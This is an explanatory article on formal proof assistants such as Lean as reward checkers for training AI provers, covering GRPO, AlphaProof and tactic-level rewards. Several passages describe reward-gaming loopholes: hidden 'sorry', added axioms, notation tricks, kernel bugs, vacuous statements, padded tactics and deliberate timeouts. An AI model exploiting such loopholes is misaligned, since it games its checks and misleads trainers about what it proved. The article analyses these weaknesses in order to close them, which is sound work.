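# Formal proof assistants as verifiers for reinforcement learning

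## How a proof assistant checks a proof and how its verdict becomes a reward

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step of the proofs. The best known are Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, which was called Coq until 2025. Mathematicians use them to determine whether a long argument is correct, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification. In recent years they have also been used to train AI. A language model writes a formal proof, the proof assistant accepts or rejects it, and the training procedure makes proofs like the accepted ones more likely. This is reinforcement learning, a family of methods that adjust a model toward outputs with a higher score, or reward.

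Proof assistants are attractive as verifiers because their scores are reliable. A test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of, and a model acting as judge may approve an answer that merely sounds right. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which describes an early Lean prover from the Chinese company DeepSeek, notes that reinforcement learning on language models typically relies on a trained reward model, while a proof assistant verifies each proof rigorously. How far that rigor extends depends on what the proof assistant checks.

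### One proof, from source text to kernel

Most AI work on formal proof uses Lean. An introductory chapter, Lean's *Tactics*, begins with a theorem small enough to follow in full. With its two assumptions renamed `h1` and `h2`, it reads:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (h1 : p) (h2 : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact h1
  apply And.intro
  exact h2
  exact h1
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It means that "p and q and p" holds for any propositions p and q, given a proof `h1` of p and a proof `h2` of q. Everything after `by` is the proof, a list of tactics. A tactic is a command that carries out one step of a proof or searches for it.

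The proof starts with one goal, p ∧ q ∧ p. The first tactic, `apply And.intro`, uses the rule that a proof of A and a proof of B together make a proof of "A and B", so Lean replaces the goal with two smaller ones, p and q ∧ p. The line `exact h1` closes the first of these with the assumption `h1`. A second `apply And.intro` splits q ∧ p into q and p, and the last two lines close those, so no goals remain. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026), who created Lean, compares this process to a computer game in which the board shows the open goals and the tactics are the moves.

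Lean does not take the five lines of tactics themselves as the proof. The reference manual's chapter Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the route they take. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree. Then the elaborator, a large and complicated piece of software, expands abbreviations, fills in what the writer left implicit, runs the tactics, and produces an expression in Lean's core language, which is far simpler than the one people type. For the theorem above, a newer edition of the Lean textbook prints the result, which with the same renaming reads:

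```
fun p q h1 h2 => ⟨h1, h2, h1⟩
```

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that in Lean a proposition is a type and a proof is a term of that type. This proof term is a function that takes two propositions, p and q, and a proof of each, and returns a bundle of proofs for p, q and p. Lean therefore checks a proof by type checking, the same sort of test a compiler uses to stop a programmer from passing a word to a function that expects a number.

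The kernel, the small trusted part of Lean, performs that test. In the decisive step, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, the kernel works out the term's type for itself and compares it with the statement the user declared. Here the two agree, so Lean adds the theorem to its stock of known facts. If a buggy tactic had produced ⟨h1, h2, h2⟩, the kernel would have computed the type p ∧ q ∧ q, found that it differs from the declared statement, and rejected the term.

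The kernel checks a proof term the same way however it was produced. A tactic can run an enormous search or call an outside program, and nobody has to trust either, because the result still has to pass the kernel. Logicians call this design the de Bruijn criterion. It is also why a language model can work with Lean even though its proofs are unreliable. The official kernel is a C++ program that leaves inferring omitted details to the elaborator, and other programmers have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean itself.

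People rarely prove theorems from scratch. Lean users build on Mathlib, a community-reviewed library. In May 2026, de Moura put its size at more than 270,000 theorems in 2.2 million lines. A proof can cite any of these theorems by name, so a good part of a model's skill is finding the right one.

Rocq works much like Lean. According to the *Tactics* chapter of its manual, tactics transform the state of an incomplete proof until the proof is complete. A kernel then checks the resulting term. Isabelle follows an older design, and the teaching text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* compares the two. In Isabelle, a theorem is a value of a protected type, and other code can obtain one only by calling a small set of trusted inference functions. These functions check each step as the proof is built, so Isabelle doesn't need to keep a proof term. An error in one of them would be as damaging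 as an error in Lean's kernel.

### The statement and the proof

The kernel compares a proof with a statement. It has no access to what the author of the statement had in mind. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard illustrates the gap on the Xena blog, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), with a definition equivalent to this one:

```
import Mathlib

def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
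```

Lean compiles the statement that no natural numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is at least 3. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the theorem is about positive whole numbers, and Lean's natural numbers ℕ include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Adding the assumption that x, y and z are not zero fixes it. Compiling a statement shows only that it is well-formed. The only protection Lean offers here is that no proof of the false statement will compile.

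In training, a false statement of this kind mostly wastes computing time, because every legitimate attempt to prove it fails and receives no reward. A formal statement that is easier than the intended theorem does more harm. A model can receive full reward for proving the easier statement, and neither the kernel nor the training code can detect the mismatch.

A statement also includes every definition it mentions, and these can be long. Xena cites a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib because Mathlib does not yet contain the necessary definitions. Someone has to read those lines before a Lean proof could be accepted as a proof of the conjecture.

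### From verdict to reward

The training loop starts from a collection of formal statements. The model receives one and writes several candidate proofs as text. Another program passes each proof to Lean. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), for example, used the Kimina Lean Server, which other researchers built for this purpose. The server takes the complete text of a proof and returns whether it compiled, any error messages, and whether it used `sorry`.

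Lean and Isabelle both use `sorry` as a placeholder for a missing proof. Mathematicians often outline a long proof first and fill the gaps later, so Lean accepts a theorem containing `sorry` with a warning instead of an error. If the reward depended only on the absence of errors, a proof consisting of just `sorry` would earn full reward. The usual reward is therefore 1 if Lean accepts the proof and it is complete, and 0 otherwise. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) calls this binary reward the typical choice in theorem proving. It adds that some newer systems skip specialized training and give a general-purpose model access to Lean, in which case the checker filters the model's output but is not used to train it.

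A reward of 1 is more informative than a reward of 0, because a correct proof also gets a 0 if Lean does not finish checking it within the time limit. Xin and colleagues used a limit of 300 seconds per proof when they tested their models.

The simplest way to learn from these verdicts is expert iteration, which repeatedly samples proofs, keeps those that pass, and trains on them. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022), an early application to Lean, traces the method to work by David Silver and colleagues in 2017. In *Goedel-Prover* (2025), an existing prover wrote 16 proofs for each statement, and Lean checked them all. The researchers kept one passing proof per statement, chosen at random if there were several. They trained a base model on this collection, used the new model to write the next round of proofs, added those that passed to the collection, and trained the base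 model again. Checking required substantial compute, taking 10 hours on 8,000 CPUs, while a pass of training over the data took about 12 hours on four H100 graphics processors.

Expert iteration is still in use, though its basic form discards failed attempts. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), the prover revises its last failed attempt until it reaches a correct proof or the budget runs out, and the successful revisions join the training data.

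Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, learns from failures as well. DeepSeek researchers introduced it in a paper on mathematical reasoning, DeepSeekMath, and it has become a standard method for training reasoning models. For each theorem the model writes a group of proofs, and the algorithm scores each proof against the rest of its group. *OR Else* (2026) gives the formula, which in words is

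advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A proof's advantage is positive if its reward is above the group's average and negative if it is below. *Token Hidden Reward* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplified formula for rewards of 0 and 1. If q is the fraction of the group's proofs that are accepted, an accepted proof gets an advantage of √((1−q)/q) and a rejected one gets −√(q/(1−q)).

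Take a group of four proofs of which Lean accepts one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The accepted proof gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected proof gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other outcomes follow in the same way:

| Accepted proofs | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
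| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | – |
| 1 of 32 | +5.57 | −0.18 |

(Software that computes the standard deviation with the other common convention, dividing by one less than the group size, would give +1.50 and −0.50 for one success in four.)

The update then raises the probability of every token, or word fragment, in the accepted proof and lowers the probability of those in the rejected ones, in proportion to the advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set limit in one round. Deng and colleagues set this limit at 20 percent. All tokens of a proof share the same advantage, so if a rejected proof has nine good steps and one bad one, the update penalizes all ten equally.

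When the proofs sampled for a theorem all fail or all succeed, every reward equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Xin and colleagues, who describe the binary reward as accurate but sparse, addressed this by keeping about 4,500 theorems on which the model already had a moderate success rate and sampling 32 proofs for each. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, likewise chose problems that were hard but within the model's reach. They drew 256 problems per round and sampled 32 proofs for each, for a total of 8,192 verdicts. Deng and colleagues, working on ordinary mathematics problems, discarded samples with zero advantage and drew new ones until the batch was full.

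Training on Lean's verdicts slightly improved the 2024 model by Xin and colleagues. With 128 attempts per problem, its success rate rose from 50.4 to 51.6 percent on miniF2F, a test of high-school competition problems, and from 15.9 to 18.2 percent on a set of undergraduate exercises. That year Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which also trained on Lean's verdicts, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

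In the last row of the table, one success among 32 attempts gets an advantage of 5.57, so GRPO reinforces rare successes on hard problems most strongly. This is desirable when the proof is genuine, but if Lean accepted the proof because of a loophole, GRPO reinforces the loophole just as strongly. This is most likely to happen on problems the model cannot solve with a genuine proof.

### What an accepted proof guarantees

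When a sound checker accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the system's axioms, given the definitions it uses. An axiom is a statement that the system accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, which the Lean manual lists under *Axioms*. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Another provides an element of any type that is not empty. The third concerns quotients, which let mathematicians treat related objects as equal.

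Users can add axioms, and Lean cannot check whether they are true. The manual's example declares `False` as an axiom and then proves 2 = 5 in a single line. The kernel is correct to accept this proof, because anything follows from a false assumption. `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, similarly relies on an axiom named `sorryAx` that can prove any statement. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those that enter through lemmas several steps away, so its output shows whether any part of the proof is missing.

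The guarantee does not cover whether the statement expresses what its author meant, or whether it was worth proving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, observes, for example, that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. The guarantee also does not cover any plain-language explanation a model writes alongside its proof, since Lean skips comments.

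The guarantee can fail in five places:

- The proof may be missing, with a `sorry` in the theorem or in a lemma it uses that the reward code fails to detect.
- The file may add an axiom from which the theorem follows cheaply.
- Code in the file may alter the meaning of the source text, because a Lean command can change the notation for the lines after it, so that a familiar-looking statement elaborates to something else.
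- The kernel may have a bug, like the one fixed in July 2026 in Lean (2026), through which a malicious metaprogram (code that runs while Lean checks the file) could get any theorem accepted.
- The statement may be wrong from the start, through a slip in translation or an overlooked convention such as Lean's 1/0 = 0.

How carefully a proof needs to be checked depends on who wrote it. The validation chapter of the Lean manual separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the reader, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For an honest proof, a build without errors or warnings is enough in everyday work, provided the imported libraries are sound. A training loop that reads only Lean's success status and its `sorry` flag gets about that level of assurance. For malicious proofs, the manual recommends Comparator, which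 builds the untrusted file in isolation, replays its proof through the kernel, and checks that the theorem matches a trusted statement, which a person must write correctly in a separate file.

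## AlphaProof: training a prover at scale on Lean's verdict

AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind prover that reached silver-medal standard in 2024, shows what training on Lean's verdicts can achieve with a very large amount of computing power. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes its design, which follows AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Every game of chess starts from the same position, but a prover needs a new theorem for each attempt. Producing enough theorems took more computing power than the reinforcement learning itself.

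### From a million problems to 80 million statements

AlphaProof is built around a network with 3 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, with all Lean code removed. They then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, each pairing a proof state (the open goals and available assumptions) with the tactic a person applied. In this second stage, the network learned Lean's syntax and began to estimate how many steps a proof still needs.

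The next step was autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. The researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as a translator on about 2,500 problems that experts had translated into Lean by hand. They then improved it using problems for which they already had a trusted Lean version. The translator wrote a new version of each problem, and AlphaProof, running with little compute, tried to prove that the two versions were equivalent. Translations that passed were added to the training data, which grew to about 70,000 examples. A wrong translation can still pass if AlphaProof can prove both versions outright, because any two true statements are logically equivalent. A small search budget makes that unlikely for hard problems but not for easy ones.

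The translator eventually turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements. It produced several versions of each problem, and the researchers ran it again whenever it improved. Translation used about 100,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), compared with 80,000 for the main reinforcement learning. Many of the statements were wrong. On 50 representative Olympiad problems, a single translation was correct 60 percent of the time.

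### Searching one tactic at a time

The provers described so far write a whole proof and then send it to Lean. AlphaProof sends one tactic at a time and reads the new proof state before choosing the next. For each state, the network proposes six tactics and estimates how far the proof is from completion. Lean runs the tactics, and the search discards those that fail. The rest lead to new states, which form the branches of a tree.

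To decide which branch to extend, the search starts at the root and repeatedly picks the tactic *a* in state *s* with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c(s) · π(a|s)^(1/τ) · √(total visits to s's tactics) / (visits to a + 1).

The first term favors tactics that seem to bring the proof close to its end. If a goal appears to need T more steps, Q is 0.99^(T−1), so it is 1 for a goal one step from completion and about 0.61 for one 50 steps away. The second term favors tactics the search has rarely tried. Here π is the probability the network gives a tactic, and c(s) controls how much exploration counts. Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, which makes the factor containing π almost the same for every tactic. The network's probabilities therefore matter mostly by determining which tactics it proposes. The search can also return to a promising state and request six more tactics.

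Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals, all of which must be proved. The search then tries the unproved subgoal that looks hardest, because proving the easier ones is wasted effort if the hard one cannot be proved.

### The reward and the value of several open goals

AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for each tactic it applies, and the return from a state is the sum of these rewards until the proof is complete. A ten-tactic proof that never splits into separate goals has a return of −10, so shorter proofs score higher. When a state has several independent goals, its return is the minimum of their returns, which is the return of the goal with the longest proof.

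In the proof of p ∧ q ∧ p traced earlier, the first tactic leaves the goals p and q ∧ p. The goal p needs one more tactic, so its return is −1. The goal q ∧ p needs another split and then one tactic on each side, so its return is −2. The minimum is −2, and the −1 for the first tactic brings the return for the whole theorem to −3. Counting −1 for every tactic would have given −5.

Hubert and colleagues chose the minimum because it encourages the prover to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty. A split into two goals that need five tactics each has a return of −5, while a split into goals that need nine tactics and one tactic has a return of −9, although both splits need ten tactics in total.

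This reward does not distinguish a valid proof from an invalid one. AlphaProof instead uses Lean's verdict to select its training data. Proofs that Lean accepts go into a large store, and the network learns to predict their tactics and the number of steps remaining at each point. Failed attempts do not change the network. In this respect AlphaProof is closer to expert iteration than to GRPO.

The search environment contains two axioms that could prove anything. One works like `sorry` and temporarily closes the other goals while the prover works on one of them. The second lets the environment replace a goal with its negation. Both are private, which makes them hard for the prover to reach. The researchers also ran every finished proof through the standard Lean program in a separate file and checked that it used only Lean's three ordinary axioms.

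### Proving or refuting every statement

A scheduling program assigns each statement to AlphaProof to either prove or refute, chosen at random with equal odds. Refuting a statement means proving its negation, and Lean checks that proof like any other. To favor statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, the scheduler gives them a weight of 1, compared with 0.1 for statements that remain unsolved after repeated attempts and 0.001 for statements proved 12 times in a row, according to Hubert and colleagues. It never retries a refuted statement.

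Many bad translations are tolerable because AlphaProof can refute statements as well as prove them. A system that can only prove statements learns nothing from the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to exclude zero. AlphaProof can refute that version by setting x, y and z to 0 and n to 3, and the network can learn from the refutation because it is correct mathematics. The training data needs only a formal statement and a valid proof of it or its negation, so the statement doesn't have to match the original problem. During training, the share of undecided statements fell until only a fraction remained.

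Trying to refute statements does not expose a translation that is true but much easier than the original, because a true statement has no refutation. Nor does it expose a vacuous statement, whose assumptions contradict each other. If a theorem assumes that x is both positive and negative, refuting it would require a number with both properties, while proving it takes a line or two. Training on many such statements could teach a prover to look for contradictory assumptions before attempting the mathematics. AlphaProof gives very low weight to statements it proves every time, which limits how often it practices on these flawed statements, but also on easy statements that have nothing wrong with them.

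Refuting a wrong formal statement also doesn't establish whether the intended theorem is true. One wrong statement is acceptable among 80 million training problems, but not in a benchmark. Hubert and colleagues therefore corrected miniF2F before testing AlphaProof on it, since some of its statements were false and others had contradictory assumptions.

### Training on variants of one problem

If AlphaProof never solves a hard problem, Lean's verdict gives it nothing to learn from. A longer search sometimes helps. For the hardest problems, the researchers used test-time reinforcement learning, which continues training on a curriculum built around the problem after AlphaProof receives it.

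A Gemini model writes variants of the problem in Lean, guided by 791 examples. Some variants are special cases or generalizations, and others are possible lemmas or analogous problems. A program adds more by systematically altering the assumptions and the goal. Promising variants serve as models for further ones, for up to 15 rounds. This yields hundreds of thousands of distinct statements for a single problem. Nobody checks whether they are true, because the prove-or-refute scheme makes that unnecessary. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original until it solves the original or the budget runs out.

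The table shows the share of problems solved on three benchmarks at different budgets per problem. The Olympiad set has 258 past non-geometry problems, and the Putnam set has 189 problems from an American undergraduate competition.

| Budget per problem | miniF2F | Past Olympiads | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
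| Test-time training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing the compute budget 1,000-fold, from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days, raises AlphaProof's solve rate by about 15 percentage points on the two harder sets. The gains were uneven across subjects. With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the Olympiad problems in number theory but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

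### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems, worth seven points each. The researchers froze AlphaProof's main training before the problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges, who mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve a formally stated problem, agreed to this. The experts' first attempts to formalize P5, one of the combinatorics problems, failed, and the work took more than a day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator correctly formalized P1, P2 and P6, the three problems AlphaProof went on to solve.

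These three problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as finding all numbers with some property. Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It eliminated 99 percent of the wrong answers for P1 and 98 percent for P2, but only 7 percent for P6, the hardest problem of the year. It then proved the correct answers using test-time training, which took two to three days per problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours for all six.

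A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving the formal version, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave each solution full marks, for 28 points out of 42. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) puts the gold threshold at 29 points. Of the 609 contestants, 58 reached that threshold and only five solved P6.

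### Seed-Prover 1.5 and NanoProof

A year later, ByteDance's prover needed far less computation per problem. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, Chen, Chen, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that works in lemmas, which are larger than AlphaProof's single tactics but smaller than a whole proof. In each attempt, the model can make up to 28 tool calls to check a lemma in Lean, search Mathlib or run Python code, and it keeps the lemmas that Lean accepts. The reward is 1 if Lean verifies the complete proof and −1 otherwise. During training, the success rate on the training problems rose from about 50 to nearly 90 percent, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

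The ByteDance researchers removed every statement that their starting model could not prove in any of several ways, instead of refuting bad statements during training. This filter removes false statements and true ones that are too hard, but it keeps vacuous statements and ones that are too easy, unless the model proves them so often that a second filter drops them.

The full system solved 580 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, or 88 percent, using about 10 days on one Nvidia H20 chip per problem. It also solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours. Formal rewards account for only part of these results. The prover trained on Lean's verdicts solved 359 of the PutnamBench problems by itself, with less compute. The full system adds a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and another that turns them into outlines in Lean, and the outline model's reward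 depends partly on a language model acting as judge. Chen and colleagues report that the system also solved some open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but that these were either relatively simple or had become trivial through faulty translation.

Neither DeepMind nor ByteDance released everything needed to repeat its training. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) of Charles University rebuilt AlphaProof's basic design and published the data, code and trained network. Their 1-billion-parameter prover learned from about 97,000 machine-translated statements in 45 hours on four AMD accelerators. It used roughly 1/60,000 of AlphaProof's total computation and solved 50.8 percent of the miniF2F test problems, while AlphaProof solved 96.3 percent at its smallest search budget.

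Their prover communicated with Lean through a program called Lean REPL, which runs tactics one by one and originally did not pass their results to the kernel. As a result, the program accepted 12 incorrect proofs from the prover that Lean itself rejected. The REPL's maintainers then had the kernel check the whole proof term after every tactic, but this check rejected some correct proofs with several branches. Kripner and Straka instead check only the piece that each tactic adds, and they confirm every finished proof separately in Lean.

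### General models and what their makers disclose

In 2026 general-purpose models caught up with the specialized provers. By late October, three of Anthropic's Claude models had scored 100 percent on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a test of formally verified proofs. The cheapest, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took about six minutes and cost about 56 cents per problem. General models have also produced new mathematics with Lean proofs. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased Claude model raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. In November a mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the hypothesis itself. *About*, a page from Lean's developer, Lean FRO, credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with helping to establish a stronger bound on gaps between primes,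 also with a Lean proof.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of this ability comes from training on Lean's verdicts. The models may have learned mainly from ordinary mathematics and code and used Lean only to check their work. Some makers of specialized models disclose more. Mistral AI says it used a reinforcement learning method called CISPO in training *Leanstral 1.5* (2026), a freely available Lean model that solved 587 of 672 PutnamBench problems.

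The closest thing to a direct comparison is DeepMind's *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). It describes an agent in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes proofs, receives Lean's error messages and can call AlphaProof for help. The agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. A simpler agent with only Gemini and Lean then solved the same nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest, so AlphaProof's specialized training was not essential for any of them. Because the researchers chose these problems after the full agent had solved them, the comparison cannot show whether the simpler agent would have solved all nine at a reasonable cost if it had started with the original 353. It also doesn't show how much of Gemini's own skill in Lean comes from training with formal rewards.

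## Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning: rewards finer than proved or not proved

Most of the provers described so far learn from a single reward per proof. A proof that fails only at its last line gets the same 0 as random text, and on a hard theorem almost every attempt gets 0. If a prover has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, all 32 attempts in a group fail about 97 percent of the time, and such a group gives GRPO no training signal.

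Stronger provers also have the opposite problem of solving many of the available theorems every time. In *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two provers at the Chinese company Kuaishou, each only on theorems it had solved in one to four of eight attempts. The same collection of problems yielded 3,800 usable theorems for the weaker prover and 1,700 for the stronger one.

When Lean rejects a proof, its error messages give the position of the failing step, and its elaborator records which goals each tactic leaves open. Researchers have used this information, and other signals such as proof length, to build rewards finer than proved or not proved. Each added reward also gives the model something to optimize besides proving the theorem.

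### A score for every tactic

Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, use Lean's error reports to score individual tactics. Their training code goes through a proof's tactics in the order the model wrote them and looks for the first one with an error. If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic gets a reward of 1. If Lean rejects it, the tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the failing tactic and all later ones get −0.10.

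Kim and Yun use the term "first-error propagation" for the treatment of tactics after the first error. A language model writes from left to right, so these tactics continue from an invalid proof, even if some look fine by themselves.

The next step is to turn these scores into advantages for tokens. To GRPO's advantage, which is the same for every token of a proof, Kim and Yun add a second term that applies only to the first token of each tactic:

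advantage = (proof reward − group mean) / group standard deviation + F × (tactic reward − group mean).

F is 1 for the first token of a tactic and 0 for all others. The first token usually belongs to the tactic's name, such as `apply` or `have`, and the choice of tactic largely determines how the proof continues. The group mean in both terms is the share of the group's proofs that Lean accepted.

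Take the small theorem from the first section, with a mistake in the third of its five tactics:

```
theorem test (p q : Prop) (h1 : p) (h2 : q) : p ∧ q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact h1
  exact h2   -- error
  exact h2
  exact h1
```

At the third tactic the goal is q ∧ p, but `h2` proves only q, so Lean reports an error. Suppose Lean accepted one of the other three proofs in a group of four. The group mean is then 0.25, and every token of the failed proof gets −0.58 from the first term. The second term adds the following:

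| Tactic | Tactic reward | Reward − group mean | Advantage of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `apply And.intro` | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| `exact h1` | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| `exact h2` (error) | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| `exact h2` | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 |
| `exact h1` | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

In the accepted proof, the first token of each tactic gets 1.73 + 0.75 = +2.48 and the other tokens get +1.73.

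The two correct steps of the failed proof still lose probability, only slightly less than the wrong one, so the method doesn't reward a good beginning.

When all four proofs fail, the tactic rewards remain at −0.05 and −0.10, so the model still learns which tactics to avoid, though nothing more. It would not learn this with plain GRPO.

### Small gains on two benchmarks

Kim and Yun tested the method on two provers with 7 billion parameters each. One was STP-Lean, which researchers had trained on theorems that a model made up. The other was DeepSeek's 2024 prover, which Kim and Yun first fine-tuned on 500,000 proofs from the STP data. They then trained both with reinforcement learning on 10,000 examples, with four proofs per theorem and a 15-second limit on each check. A run took less than a day on four GPUs.

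The table gives the percentage of problems solved within 32 and 64 attempts on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of exercises from undergraduate textbooks.

| Prover and reward | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, no further training | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| STP-Lean, proof reward only (GRPO) | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| STP-Lean, proof and tactic rewards | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
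| DeepSeek, no further training | 54.9 | 57.2 | 16.8 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek, proof reward only (GRPO) | 55.3 | 57.4 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek, proof and tactic rewards | 56.3 | 57.8 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

Adding tactic rewards improved on GRPO in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is STP-Lean on ProofNet with 64 attempts, where neither kind of training helped. The gains are small. The largest improvement over GRPO was 1.4 points, or about three more of the 244 problems in the miniF2F test, and the reported standard deviations reach 1 point. STP-Lean trained with tactic rewards alone did worse than with GRPO at 64 attempts, solving 56.8 percent of miniF2F and 17.9 percent of ProofNet.

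In further tests with STP-Lean, removing first-error propagation lowered the miniF2F score at 64 attempts from 59.2 to 58.2 percent, and spreading the tactic term over all tokens lowered it to 57.8. Giving every tactic of a failed proof the same −0.10 made little difference on miniF2F (57.7 percent with 32 attempts and 58.7 with 64), though it lowered the ProofNet score by about a point. At least on miniF2F, much of the gain may come from putting extra weight on the choice of tactic rather than from separating valid steps from invalid ones.

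### Padding, dead ends and timeouts

Under this scheme, a rejected proof can never receive a positive advantage, so Lean's result for the whole proof remains decisive. The scheme still has weaknesses.

Rewarding individual tactics can encourage padding, because every tactic in an accepted proof gets the same bonus, even if it does nothing. Provers already pad their proofs. Kim and Yun reproduce an attempt by STP-Lean that ends with nine copies of `<;> assumption`, which searches the assumptions for a proof of any goals left by the previous step, although that step was meant to leave none. The attempt failed for another reason, but in an accepted proof the reward would have reinforced the nine copies along with the real steps.

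Steps can also be valid without advancing the proof. On a 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that asks for all functions satisfying a given equation, the trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers into the equation and simplified the results. It then called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, which cannot handle an unknown function. The `omega` call got −0.10, while the substitutions got a milder −0.05 even though they didn't help the proof.

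When Lean exceeds the 15-second limit, the training code records a 0 for both the proof and its tactics. Since 0 is higher than −0.05, a model that cannot prove a theorem scores best by writing a tactic that runs past the limit. Scoring the tactics of timed-out proofs at −0.10 would remove this incentive.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed that rewards for single steps can be added without changing which behavior is best, if the bonus for each step equals the change in some fixed score of the state. A detour that returns to the same state then earns no bonus overall, because its gains and losses cancel. For proofs, the ideal score would be the probability of completing the proof from the current state.

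Kim and Yun use this theorem to motivate their design but don't claim that it guarantees anything. The theorem requires a single score that applies to all proofs. Kim and Yun show that the tactic rewards of any given proof can be written as changes in a score, which is true of any list of numbers. In their scheme, the same opening steps get 1 or −0.05 depending on how the proof ends.

### Rewards that a rejected proof can earn

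Ji and colleagues let the model consult Lean while it reasons. The model writes a proof between special markers, Lean checks it, and the model uses the error messages to revise it. Correct formatting earns a reward of about 0.2, compared with about 1 for the compilation result.

A model can produce the markers without doing any mathematics, and GRPO can greatly amplify this small reward. Suppose all four proofs in a group fail and three of them have the right format. The rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the well-formatted failures get +0.58 and the other gets −1.73, the same values as if three of the four proofs had been correct. Ji and colleagues avoid this by training only on groups in which Lean accepted some proofs and rejected others.

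Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning raised a small version of the Kimina prover from 63.1 to 68.4 percent on miniF2F with 32 attempts, and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter V2 prover from 75.6 to 76.6 percent. Training with the same rewards but without Lean's messages reached 65.5 and 75.6 percent, so the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning came from the error messages rather than the reward design. On ProofNet with 128 attempts, the Kimina prover rose from 11.8 to 18.2 percent, while the DeepSeek prover stayed at about 25 percent.

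DeepSeek-Prover-V2 plans a proof as a list of lemmas before writing it in Lean, where the command `have` introduces an intermediate lemma. Ren and colleagues noticed during training that the finished proofs often departed from the plan, so for the early training steps they added a consistency reward that penalizes proofs that leave out planned lemmas. They report that this improved accuracy, especially on theorems that need many proof steps, but they give no figure for the improvement in their description of the method.

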